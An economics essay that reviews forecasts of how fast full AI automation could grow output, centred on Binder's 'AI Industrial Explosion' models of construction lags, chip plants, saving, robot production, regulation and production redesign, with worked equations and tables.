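The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on them. Saving 13% on 5% of all tasks, for example, would raise productivity by 0.65%. He estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, or roughly 0.06 percentage points a year. In June 2026 he still expected about 0.55% over the next decade, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*.

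Acemoglu took both inputs from existing studies, and they are now badly out of date. According to Binder, researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, and AI has begun to produce original proofs of long-standing open problems in mathematics. Other researchers have put different numbers into the same framework and got much higher estimates. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic got 0.7 to 1.8 points a year using records of how people work with its Claude models. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got 0.7 points in 2024 after questioning some of Acemoglu's choices.

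National statistics are still inconclusive. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson puts US productivity growth at about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the ten-year average, and attributes the increase to AI, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns against such an optimistic reading.

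Even with better inputs, Acemoglu's method would suit only small changes. It multiplies two fractions, so it can never give more than a one-off gain of 100%, and it does not account for robots that build robots. It is a reasonable way to estimate what today's AI will add while people still do most of the work, but it is of very little use for studying an economy in which they do not.

### When computing can do all essential work

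*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes instead that computers can do every kind of work with some finite amount of computation, including physical work through machines they control, and that total computation grows without limit. The paper distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy or maintaining infrastructure, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, such as the arts or hospitality, which need not.

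In this model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. Suppose only people maintained power stations. As the rest of the economy grew, an extra hour of maintenance would become more and more valuable, until it was worth more than the computation needed to replace it. Somebody would then automate it. This reasoning doesn't apply to supplementary work, which may or may not be automated.

After that, people add to output without limiting its growth. If all work is bottleneck work, output equals

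*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the amount of computation, *H* is the amount it would take to replace all human workers, and *A* is the output from each unit. As *Q* grows, *H* becomes negligible and output grows as fast as computation. Workers earn the value of the computation they save. Restrepo finds that wages are higher on average than before AGI, but they stop rising with output, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

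The model describes where an economy ends up but not when. Its result also depends on computers being able to do every bottleneck task. *What will remain for people to do* gives three reasons why people might keep some work: they may have a comparative advantage in it, customers may prefer a person, or society may want a human to make moral judgements. Restrepo answers the first with his power-station argument. On the second, he argues that enough computation could make up for the missing human touch, as with an AI therapist that is always available and never tires. That is less convincing when customers want a person for their own sake, as sports fans may. But such demand does not stop industries like steel from expanding.

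### GDP, and machines, metal and energy

Weak links are a strong argument against explosive growth in GDP. Binder concedes that cost disease is real. In the earlier example, where factories made a hundred times as many goods, the chained index rose tenfold only because people kept spending half their income on goods. With an elasticity of 0.3 between goods and services, the index would rise by about 35%, and almost all spending would go to services. The formula implies that services would become more than four million times as expensive relative to goods, so the 35% should not be taken literally.

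People also might not want a hundred times as many goods. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day. Others replied that governments could use the output for an arms race, or that whoever controlled the factories could keep building more of them. Binder's figures show how fast production could grow, but demand would keep up only if the output had a use like these.

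Tasks that still need people matter for physical output only if the production of machines, metal and energy depends on them. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, including calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Only the wiring and the negotiation have much to do with building factories, so Binder is right that the growth rate does not depend on whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters.

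He is less convincing when he says that objections that ignore the production data miss the point. Construction makes up about a fifth of output in his fastest-growing economy. If robots could not wire buildings, or if safety rules reserved the job for people, physical output would hit the same limit as GDP.

That ceiling could be quite high, because the industries that would have to grow most are small today. Construction, machinery, metals, electronics and vehicles make up about a tenth of American output. Suppose that they employ about a tenth of all workers and that a twentieth of their work still needs people. That work would occupy one worker in 200 at first, so these industries could grow 200-fold before they ran out of workers. Even if a third of their work still needed people, they could grow 30-fold, or almost five doublings. But to reach these limits, all other workers would have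 to leave their present jobs and learn the work in these industries that robots could not do.

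## Building and delivery delays

Even if robots did every job on a building site, a new factory would produce nothing until they finished it. The construction lag is the time between committing materials to new capital and that capital starting to produce. Today this lag adds little to the cost of a factory, but in an economy that doubles every few months it can more than double that cost.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a factory that opens two years later. In an economy growing 3% a year, the same money invested in capital that worked immediately would have grown to $106 million by opening day. In an economy growing at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, it would have grown to almost $500 million. The factory would then have to be worth about five times its cost to justify the wait.

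### Growth when new capital has to wait

Take an economy with one good, in which each unit of capital produces *a* units of new capital a year and nothing wears out. New capital starts working *T* years after the economy produces it, so the working stock *K* grows by whatever the economy made *T* years ago:

increase in *K* per year = *a* × (*K* as it was *T* years ago).

If the stock grows steadily at a rate *g*, it was smaller *T* years ago by a factor of e^(−*gT*). Dividing both sides by today's stock gives

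*g* = *a* × e^(−*gT*).

The growth rate appears on both sides, so the equation is easiest to solve by trial. With *a* = 1 and a delay of half a year, a guess of 0.70 works, because e^(−0.35) is also 0.70. The delay therefore lowers the growth rate from 1 to 0.70.

| Output per unit of capital (*a*) | No delay | Six-month delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.030 (23 years) | 0.030 (23 years) | 0.028 (24 years) |
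| 1 | 1.0 (8 months) | 0.70 (12 months) | 0.43 (20 months) |
| 10 | 10 (25 days) | 2.65 (3 months) | 1.1 (8 months) |
| 100 | 100 (2.5 days) | 5.7 (6 weeks) | 2.0 (4 months) |

*Growth rate per year, with the doubling time in brackets.*

When the delay is short compared with the doubling time, the growth rate stays close to *a*, and machines that produce twice as much make the economy grow almost twice as fast. Better machines help much less when the delay is long. Rearranging the equation gives *g* = ln(*a*/*g*)/*T*, so *a* affects growth only through a logarithm. With a six-month delay, raising *a* from 10 to 100 only about doubles the growth rate.

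Shortening the delay then helps more than raising output. With *a* = 10 and a six-month delay, doubling the output of every machine raises growth from 2.65 to 3.5, while halving the delay raises it to 3.8. With *a* = 1, doubling output raises growth from 0.70 to 1.13, while halving the delay raises it only to 0.82. The two changes help about equally when the delay is 1.4 times the doubling time.

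### Delays in the American figures

Binder's calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* multiplies the required amount of each capital good by e^(*gT*), where *g* is the growth rate and *T* is the delay for that good. Faster growth increases this multiplier, which in turn slows growth, so the calculation starts from a guessed growth rate and repeats until the rate stops changing. It uses one delay for structures and another for all other capital goods, here called equipment.

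| Equipment delay | No structure delay | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 5 weeks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

*Growth rate per year, with plants running day and night and robots and computing at central cost.*

The longest delays in the table stretch the doubling time from about 10 months to 18, which fits Binder's statement that the economy would still double in well under two years. The published figure of 0.59 is lower than the table's 0.66 for similar delays because it also includes more expensive mining, oil and gas. The one-good equation gives nearly the same answers as the table. With *a* = 0.79 and a six-month delay on everything, it gives 0.59, compared with 0.58 in the table. Doubts about Binder's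 delay results should therefore be about the lengths of the delays, not the method.

These delays are shorter than construction times because builders spread their purchases over the project. If a factory takes six months to build and spending is even, the builder buys the first materials six months before it is finished and the last just before, so the average delay is three months. The two-year column therefore corresponds to buildings that take four years, and the six-month delay behind the published figure corresponds to buildings that take one year.

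This shortcut becomes less accurate as growth speeds up, because the earliest materials account for a disproportionate share of the cost. For a year-long project at a growth rate of 0.6, the shortcut gives a penalty factor of 1.35, compared with a true value of 1.37. At a growth rate of 2.65, it gives 3.8, compared with 5.0. The shortcut also leaves out any testing after construction, when the entire cost of the factory is tied up.

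A later part of the series gives each industry its own delays, based on how long real projects take. It adds time for bringing heavy plants such as smelters, refineries and chip factories into service, and for making and shipping the goods that factories use up. It assumes, generously, that AI removes all regulatory delay, and that robots match the fastest projects so far. Growth then comes to 0.68 (0.66 in the table), compared with 0.63 for the version with two delays, so the extra detail changes little at these growth rates.

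### Permits, queues and single shifts

Some projects already move quickly. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days in 2019, while most factories take one to two years. In 2024, xAI installed the first 100,000 processors of its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days, although it started with an existing factory building. Chip plants take longer. TSMC began building its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, in April 2022 and, with crews working around the clock, opened it in February 2024. Volume production began at the end of that year.

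Much of the delay comes from working hours. American construction runs about 40 of the week's 168 hours. Working around the clock would cut a job of one to two years to three to six months, which is also how long Binder expects robot crews to take. This calculation assumes that crews never wait for deliveries or for materials to dry.

Queues cause even longer delays. BofA Global Research's *AI 10 secret ingredients* puts the lead time for power equipment at three to five years, but Binder estimates that a large transformer takes only about three months to make, so customers spend most of that time waiting their turn. *The Grid Can't Wait and Neither Can America*, by the infrastructure investor Stonepeak, puts the median wait to connect a project to the American grid at nearly five years.

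Binder is right to leave order backlogs out of the delay equation, since a queue ties up no capital if the builder buys nothing until it ends. But if the economy doubled every year, a five-year queue would have to hold applications for about 31 times the capacity already running. Regulators would need to approve projects on that scale long before anyone could show they were needed. A wait after construction, such as when a finished power station has no grid connection, ties up the project's whole cost and so counts in full toward the delay.

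### Concrete, furnaces and other physical minimums

More workers or longer hours would do little to speed up some steps. Concrete hardens through a chemical reaction between cement and water rather than by drying (Practical Engineering, 2025). Temperature affects the reaction, and additives can change how soon the mix sets. Full strength often takes about a month, according to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer at a Samsung chip plant. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in six months, so a month of curing can fit within a fast build. Builders can also cast parts elsewhere while they prepare the site, so some curing overlaps with other work.

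Furnaces need a heat-resistant lining, often made from a special concrete. Operators have to heat it slowly to drive out the water left after the cement has reacted. About three-quarters of this water sits in the pores and the rest is chemically bound, according to Ceramic Industry's *What Ceramic Manufacturers Need to Know about Dryout of Refractory Castables*. If operators heat the lining too quickly, steam builds up inside and can make it crack or even explode, the American Ceramic Society warns. Binder allows one to two weeks for heating up a new high-temperature plant. Industrial researchers have tested drying agents that make explosions less likely, so it may be possible to shorten this minimum.

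Electrorefining purifies copper and nickel by depositing the metal on a plate with an electric current. It takes about a week, because a stronger current makes the metal grow in branching spikes. In Binder's design for a fast solar supply chain, copper and nickel electrorefining are the slowest processing steps, but they delay only a small share of the materials. An advanced chip takes about 90 days to pass through the factory.

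Minimum delays like these matter little when the economy doubles in a year, but they matter more when it grows faster. In the one-good economy, a five-week delay lowers growth from 1 to 0.91 per year if *a* is 1, and from 10 to 5.7 per year if *a* is 10.

### Chip plants

Chip plants involve several long delays. The Samsung engineer reports that a leading plant takes two to four years to build. The lithography machines that print the finest circuits arrive 12 to 18 months after the order, and assembling and setting up each one takes seven to nine months. Engineers then have to raise the share of chips that work by running wafers through thousands of steps, looking for defects, adjusting the process and starting again. This has taken one to two years at the most advanced plants. AI could analyse each run much faster, but the engineer argues that no simulation can replace the runs, because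 many defects only appear in volume production.

The essay concludes that even AI with capable humanoid robots would raise growth in chip-making capacity only from 7% a year to about 9% over the following two to three years. The engineer calls this a guess. It is plausible for that period, which is about as long as one plant takes to build, but it is of little use for predicting growth after the new plants open. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also considers chip production probably the slowest of the loops through which AI could improve itself. Training a new leading model, by comparison, takes about three months.

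Binder expects that a larger chip industry could make up for these delays, and the delay equation gives a rough idea of how much larger it would have to be. If the capital in a chip plant waited three years on average before producing anything, it would effectively cost about six times as much in an economy growing at 0.59 a year. Binder's test with robots and computing at ten times their central cost covers a penalty of that size for data centres, and still gives growth of 0.46 a year before other deductions. The test does not cover the chips inside ordinary machinery. Long chip delays would therefore probably slow steady growth without stopping it.

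### The cost of hurrying

Binder's calculation shortens construction times without raising construction costs. The five-month doubling in Forethought's note would require building factories about 50 times as fast as today. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to be very expensive, and perhaps impossible without better technology. They do not estimate the cost for doubling times between five months and two years, where most of the growth estimates fall.

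The 50-fold figure probably overstates the difficulty, because builders can start more factories at once instead of finishing each one sooner. If every factory took a year to build, the economy could still double every five months, provided its capital were about two and a half times as productive as it would need to be with no delay. That would be hard to achieve, but it wouldn't require building a factory in a week or two.

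Building faster is worth more when the economy grows faster. Cutting half a year from the average delay justifies paying 1.5% more for a factory when the economy grows 3% a year. At a growth rate of 0.59 it justifies paying a third more, and at 2.65 nearly four times the price. Most companies today have little reason to hurry, so the usual delay of one to two years mainly shows which schedule is cheapest. Projects in which companies were racing their competitors, such as Colossus, are better evidence of what is possible. But those companies could draw crews and equipment from a much larger economy where most projects were not rushed, which would not be possible if every project were rushed at once.

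A moderate penalty for building faster would not slow growth much. Structures make up about half of the capital in Binder's calculation. If hurrying made them a third more expensive, the economy would need about a sixth more capital for the same output. Growth would fall from 0.59 to roughly 0.5 per year, and the doubling time would rise from 14 months to about 17.

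## The first doublings: starting from today's economy

An economy can grow at its self-reproduction rate only if its industries are the right sizes relative to one another, and today's are not. The American economy makes too little machinery and metal, and much of its output is food, housing, health care and entertainment, which can't be used to build factories. Even under full automation, the small industries that make machines and metals would have to expand first.

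Suppose a country has 100 factories, of which 98 make consumer goods and two make equipment for new factories. Each equipment factory can equip one new factory a year, and every new factory also makes equipment, so the number of equipment factories doubles every year. But the country takes about 5.7 years to double its total number of factories, because the 98 consumer-goods factories don't equip new ones. The next doubling takes 1.6 years and the one after that 1.2. If ten of the original 100 factories had made equipment, the first doubling would have taken 3.5 years.

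### Investing in a separate automated sector

Binder studies this transition in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, starting with a model almost as simple. Every year, investors put a fraction *i* of today's GDP, *Y*, into a separate automated sector. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital *K* grows at the self-reproduction rate *g* on top of the new money:

increase in *K* per year = *gK* + *iY*.

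Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If an economy's capital is worth *k* years of its output, this happens after

*t* = ln(1 + *gk*/*i*)/*g* years.

With *g* = 0.6 and *k* = 3, investing 13% of GDP doubles output in 4.5 years, and investing 0.1% doubles it in 12.5. Binder's figures are about five and twelve years. Cutting investment 130-fold delays the doubling by just eight years because investment, *i*, appears only inside the logarithm. Once the sector exists, its own growth soon exceeds outside investment.

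The 13% is the share of American GDP that now goes into structures, equipment and housing. The formula assumes all this money could immediately buy automated factories. But much of it pays for houses, and the firms that build them can't quickly switch to making machine tools.

### The 71-industry model

Binder's fuller model therefore follows 71 industries separately. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much to add, and no industry can produce more than its installed capital allows. The material balance now also sets aside what consumers get today. Foreign trade and production methods stay as they are.

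The planner needs a goal, but if it is far enough in the future, the choice makes little difference to most of the plan. This is the turnpike theorem, which Binder traces to a 1958 book by the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow. A planner who wants as many shoes as possible in 20 years should spend most of that time building steel mills, machine shops and power stations in their fastest-growing proportions, and switch to shoes near the end. Similarly, a driver on a long trip goes out of the way to reach a motorway.

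In the model, machinery and metals double within months, because today's output of both is tiny compared with what rapid growth needs. Construction takes somewhat longer, and utilities are the slowest because energy is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder uses the output of utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size, because every other industry needs energy.

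| Scenario | Fastest steady growth per year | First doubling of energy | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour free, current machine use | 0.57 | 4.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| Robots and computing at central cost, current machine use | 0.53 | 4.3 years | 1.9 years | 1.5 years |
| Same cost, plants running day and night | 0.71 | 2.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |

*Each doubling time starts from the end of the previous doubling, with no construction lag.*

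The second doubling takes roughly half as long as the first, and by the third the economy is close to its steady growth rate. Running plants day and night shortens the first doubling by almost two years, because the few existing machine shops and steel mills can produce more before anyone has built new ones.

These are the shortest times the assumptions allow, because the planner never builds the wrong factory. Real investors sometimes would, and many would wait to see whether the robots worked. But the model starts from the American economy of 2017, an unfavourable starting point. China makes far more steel and machinery relative to its size, so it is closer to the example with ten equipment factories than to the one with two. Any shift towards data centres and robots before full automation would also shorten these times.

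Converting existing buildings and machines would help only a little. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, so Binder let the planner demolish some of them and reuse the parts. Even with an unrealistically high recovery rate, energy doubled only a few months sooner. Most of the assets are either already meeting people's needs or, like housing, of little use for building factories.

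### How much people save

The planner's baseline holds consumption at today's level while everything else multiplies. The share of GDP saved passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth, which a real population would be unlikely to accept. Binder therefore also caps the share of GDP that can be saved, and adds construction lags.

| Most that the economy can save | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
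|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 50% of GDP | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% of GDP | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

*Time for energy output to double once, with plants running day and night.*

Capping the saving rate at 50% barely slows the first doubling, and saving more than about 70% brings no benefit. In the early years the economy has too few machines to use the extra savings, and it cannot convert services such as haircuts into machine tools. Saving matters more afterwards. With a half-year lag, the second doubling takes another 2.3 years at 50% and 3.2 years at 30%.

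Binder thinks a first doubling in four to five years is most plausible. That requires people to save more than Americans do now. He describes 30% as roughly today's rate, but American private investment is only about 18% of GDP. If saving is capped at 20%, energy takes just under six years to double without any lag. A half-year lag adds about a year and a half in the other cases, so seven years is a fairer estimate if people save as they do now.

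Would they save more? Economists usually answer with the Ramsey rule, which describes how people who plan ahead would divide their income between the present and the future:

growth rate of consumption = (*r* − *ρ*)/*θ*.

Here *r* is the return on investment and *ρ* measures impatience, the rate at which people discount future wellbeing just because it comes later. *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income if *θ* is one, and a quarter as much if *θ* is two. People save more when the return is high and less when they are impatient or expect to be rich anyway.

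Under full automation, the return roughly equals the self-reproduction rate. With *r* = 0.6 and *ρ* = 0.02, the rule gives the following steady growth.

| *θ* | Growth rate per year | Share of net output reinvested | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 97% | 1.2 years |
| 2 | 0.29 | 48% | 2.4 years |
| 4 | 0.145 | 24% | 4.8 years |

Economists have used values across this range, and the choice changes the doubling time fourfold. Impatience has much less effect when returns are so high. Even a 10% chance each year that everyone dies, which the rule treats as extra impatience, would lower growth only from 0.29 to 0.24 when *θ* is two. Binder declines to solve the Ramsey problem for the transition because he sees no good way to choose these values, and he doubts that the rule describes how people would save during it.

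Competition could raise saving even if most people preferred to consume. Suppose two groups of owners start with equal capital, and one reinvests all its returns while the other reinvests half. At a return of 0.6 a year, the first group owns more than four-fifths of all capital after five years, so average saving rises even though neither group has changed its habits. The same arithmetic applies to countries, and a government that saw a rival pulling ahead might use taxes or subsidies to force saving up. But in an arms race, countries would put some of their extra output into weapons instead of steel mills, which would slow their growth.

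### Robots, wartime factories and memory chips

The model starts with few robots and reaches about 20 million after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, base their analysis on factories and parts instead. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and they assume that demand jumps at the end of 2027 because robots have learned to do most manual work. New factories would then take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries.

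The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong rotation at a joint. Each humanoid needs about six of the planetary type, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 robots if they were used for nothing else. Denain and Rivière still conclude that production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

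Binder considers the two forecasts broadly comparable, but this is true only of the higher range. If production climbed steadily to 7.5 million a year by the end of 2030 and doubled again in 2031, the world would have about 17 million humanoids after four years. If it reached only 2.25 million a year, there would be about 6 million. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help to build robots and assume that human managers run everything, so their figures are probably low for a fully automated economy. Such an economy could also use robots that aren't humanoids.

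Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* gets a far larger number by comparing weights. Carmakers produce about 90 million cars a year, or 135 billion kilograms. If their factories could produce half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they would make roughly a billion robots a year, and Todd thinks the switch might take less than five years. Without converting car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if production doubled annually.

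Weight is a poor guide here because the supply of parts and materials can limit production. A billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times what the world makes now. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up*, Todd mentions a suggestion that their batteries would take ten times today's lithium production. A reader of Todd's original post commented that a large factory depends on several layers of suppliers, and that the flow of parts usually limits output before the factory's own capacity does.

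The Second World War is the usual precedent for converting factories. According to Denain and Rivière, American fighter production was growing 1.25-fold a year before mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year after it, which cut its doubling time from three years to eight months. Synthetic rubber production grew more than fourfold a year, but the industry took four years to build from almost nothing. Modern cases are slower, with American and European output of artillery shells growing about 1.7-fold a year since the war in Ukraine began. All these industries could draw on a much larger economy, so they are good evidence that robot production could grow quickly, but not good evidence of how soon energy output could double.

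The data-centre boom of 2025 and 2026 is a more recent example of investors suddenly wanting far more of a specialised product. *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More* (Faisal, 2026) reports estimates from the market researcher IDC that long-term contracts and AI orders now take about half of the world's memory-chip capacity. Phone and computer makers compete for the rest. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) forecast that the average phone would cost $581 in 2026, up 27.6%. IDC's December forecast puts the price at $682 in 2027, about 50% more than in 2025, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). Phone shipments would fall 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027.

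This fits Binder's expectation that an investment boom would at first make physical goods more expensive, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction crews. He also expects higher prices to bring idle factories back into use and perhaps draw more people into factory work for a while.

The shortage is less encouraging for Binder's timetable. IDC expects no relief until late 2028, while in the model's central case new capital is working after about half a year. Caution may explain part of the wait, since a chipmaker that expands too far can lose heavily when a boom ends. But he concedes that the model's larger sectors could hide bottlenecks of this kind.

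### Getting more from human workers first

People could fill some of the gap while robots were scarce. Forethought describes an earlier stage in which AI does the thinking and humans do the physical work. Workers might wear phones or other sensors so that AI could watch what they do, advise them continuously, and coordinate large projects. This could begin before capable robots exist because it needs almost no new hardware. Forethought estimates that it could raise physical output about tenfold, and the LessWrong version of its analysis says this might happen within a few years.

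Forethought's estimate multiplies three factors. Individual workers would become twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Firms would become three times as productive, because the top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. The number of manual workers would double as people left office jobs. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down to ten.

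The first two factors probably overlap, since top firms do well partly because they hire good workers. Top firms may also have newer machines or better products, which advice cannot supply. The third factor requires roughly as many office workers as manual workers, and nearly all the office workers would have to switch to manual work.

The estimate also leaves out how the stock of machines limits output. If all three factors acted like extra labour and the stock of machines stayed the same, the 12-fold gain would raise output 5.7-fold under the textbook formula with a labour weight of 0.7. If individual workers and firms each improved only 1.5-fold, the combined factor would be 4.5 and output would rise 2.9-fold. Power stations and steel mills that already run around the clock would gain even less, and in Binder's model, doubling energy output takes about four years, with a half-year lag.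 A tenfold rise in physical output within a few years therefore looks implausible unless AI also found ways to use much less energy and material.

A smaller gain could still matter a great deal if, for example, it doubled the output of the people who build factories and machine tools, because those industries hold back the first doubling.

### Regulation, slow adoption and restraint

All these timetables assume that people want rapid growth and that governments permit it. Production tables don't cover what voters, regulators or managers would do, so it is fair to object that Binder shows rapid growth is possible without showing that it is likely.

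Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect human and organisational change to set the pace more than AI's abilities do. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They propose studying and reforming such obstacles, and ask whether drugs could safely be tested faster. Similarly, Waymo's driverless taxis work, but an interviewee in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects them to take years to replace most taxis, because the company needs factories and regulators' approval.

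Binder replies that AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, because firms already know how to use skilled labour. This argument is persuasive for office work but weaker for robots, which must be built, certified and insured. If inspections kept each finished plant idle for an extra six months, Binder's table suggests that the first doubling would take about a year and a half longer, and every later doubling would be slower too.

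Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, answers the objection about building restrictions in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He accepts that they are costly, and notes that they have pushed housing prices in New York and San Francisco to several times construction costs. But he expects some places to become "regulatory havens". If the United States banned the construction and the United Arab Emirates could raise its income a hundredfold by allowing it, he thinks the Emirates would go ahead and stricter countries would then feel pressure to follow.

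A haven that starts with 0.5% of the world's output would need between seven and eight doublings to match what the world makes today. At the pace of Binder's model, that would take more than nine years, even with plants running day and night and no construction lag. The haven could grow faster by importing machines, but the countries that make them could then slow it down by restricting exports. The United States and some of its partners already do this with advanced AI chips.

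Governments could also slow growth on purpose. One commenter on LessWrong thought that the United States and China might do so if they controlled the most advanced AI and could keep others from developing it. Binder doubts that such restraint would last, because the two would have to stop every other country from importing or building robots, and the gains from defecting would keep growing. Enforcement would be easiest in the first few years, while a defecting country still needed foreign chips, precision gears and machine tools. Once a country could make all of these itself, export controls would no longer stop it.

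## Redesigning production for speed with known methods

The growth rates and timetables so far are for an economy where robots take over today's factories and make everything the way American companies made it in 2017. But companies choose their methods to suit the prices they face. In a rich country, it is worth buying a lot of machinery to replace a worker who costs $70,000 a year, and at an interest rate of about 5% it makes sense to buy machinery that lasts for decades.

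Full automation would cut the price of labor and raise the return on investment, each more than tenfold. In Binder's central case, robots and computing do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage. The return on investment rises to roughly the self-reproduction rate, perhaps 60% a year.

Suppose a steelmaker can build either of two mills with the same output. One costs $40 million and needs five workers, while the other costs $20 million and needs 50. Wear on either mill costs 5% of its purchase price each year.

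| Yearly cost, in millions of dollars | Mill with 5 workers | Mill with 50 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Today: wages | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| Today: interest and wear | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Today: total | 4.35 | 5.5 |
| Full automation: robots and computing | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Full automation: return on capital and wear | 26 | 13 |
| Full automation: total | 26.0 | 13.3 |

The mill with five workers is cheaper today, but in the automated economy it costs twice as much to run as the other one, although neither mill has changed.

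In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how fast an economy could grow if companies redesigned production around the new prices using only current or past methods. He starts from a self-reproduction rate of 0.68 a year, or a doubling time of 12 months, which assumes that plants run day and night and construction lags are short. He concludes that redesign would raise the rate to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

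### Offices, canteens and driver's cabs

Companies spend heavily on things that only their staff need. A mining company buys lunches, rents offices, runs payroll and drives trucks with cabs. Binder went through the inputs and capital goods in the American tables and removed whatever exists only for people. This meant removing offices entirely, cutting the cost of factory buildings by 10% to exclude bathrooms, locker rooms and car parks, and cutting the cost of vehicles by 10% to exclude cabs and dashboards.

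These cuts raise growth from 0.68 to 0.88 a year and shorten the doubling time to nine and a half months. Most of the saving comes from owned and rented offices, followed by management and administrative services.

Binder is more confident in this change than in any other, and the case for removing offices is strong. Some of the smaller cuts are guesses. An automated company would no longer need advice on employment law, but it would still have to audit its accounts and decide where to invest. Binder says his estimate of how much legal, accounting and consulting work would disappear is crude, and the 10% cuts are rough as well.

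### Bringing average plants closer to the best

A manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets 40 to 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder attributes about a third of this gap to things AI could supply, namely better management, research, computing and worker skills, and the rest to prices, location and errors in the data. That leaves a gain of about 12% for a typical manufacturing industry, and he assumes 10% outside manufacturing.

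He then assumes that half of the gain saves only labour, which is worth little once labour is cheap. The other half cuts the use of every input by about 6%. In the earlier example of an economy with machines and materials, that cut raises growth from 0.51 to 0.58 a year, because cheaper materials make machines cheaper too.

The even split is uncertain because nobody has directly measured which inputs the best plants save. Binder bases it on research into how technology has changed over time and also reports results for more extreme splits in both directions.

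### Machines that wear out sooner

If output doubles every year, a company can double its money in a year by investing it elsewhere. A dollar that arrives in a year is worth 50 cents today, and one that arrives in five years is worth about three cents. A machine that lasts 30 years therefore earns 97% of its value in the first five. By the time it wears out, the economy will be about a billion times larger, and the machine's output will be tiny by comparison.

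Suppose a machine that lasts five years costs $50,000. At an interest rate of 5%, a buyer should be willing to pay up to about $176,000 for one that does the same work for 30 years. If output doubles yearly, the 30-year machine is worth only about $51,600, so a manufacturer should build the five-year machine if using thinner steel or cheaper bearings saves more than $1,600. Replacements would take up only about 3% of current production, because the machines that wear out this year were built five years ago, when factories made one thirty-second as many.

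Binder estimates how far such redesign could go with a simple formula. If a design needs *φ* times less capital for the same output, its yearly cost is

*r* × *K*/*φ* + *D* × *φ*^*η*,

where *r* is the return on capital, *K* is the capital that today's design needs and *D* is its yearly wear. The exponent *η* describes how quickly wear increases as designs get cheaper. Binder finds it by assuming that today's designs are the cheapest possible at an interest rate of 5%, which makes *η* equal to 5% divided by the yearly rate of wear. The best design then has

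*φ* = (*r*/0.05)^(1/(1+*η*)).

For a building that loses 3% of its value a year, *η* is about 1.7. At a return of 0.69, the best design under the formula costs about 37% as much. For equipment that loses 15% a year, the best design costs about 14% as much.

Binder rejects these results as unrealistic because foundations must carry their load, power lines must carry their current, and furnace linings fail abruptly above a certain temperature. He instead tries a 10% cut for all capital, which he considers cautious, and a separate limit for each good. The separate limits raise the starting rate of 0.68 to just under 0.85. About half the gain comes from cheaper non-residential structures. The same reasoning favours thin, short-lived solar panels.

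The limits for individual goods are weak evidence. The AI model Claude proposed them by listing each good's main components and judging which could be lighter or less durable, and nobody has tested them against real designs. Binder argues that the total is more reliable than any single limit, since most goods have a core that cannot shrink. Using the total helps if the errors are random, but not if Claude was too optimistic about buildings in general.

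### More robots and less machinery

Cheap robot labour would also let companies do without some machinery. A packing plant could have robots carry boxes instead of installing conveyor belts. Binder models this choice with an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, and each industry picks the cheapest mix at the new prices. In his central case, half the industries cut their ordinary machinery per unit of output by more than 50%, and half more than double their use of robots and computing.

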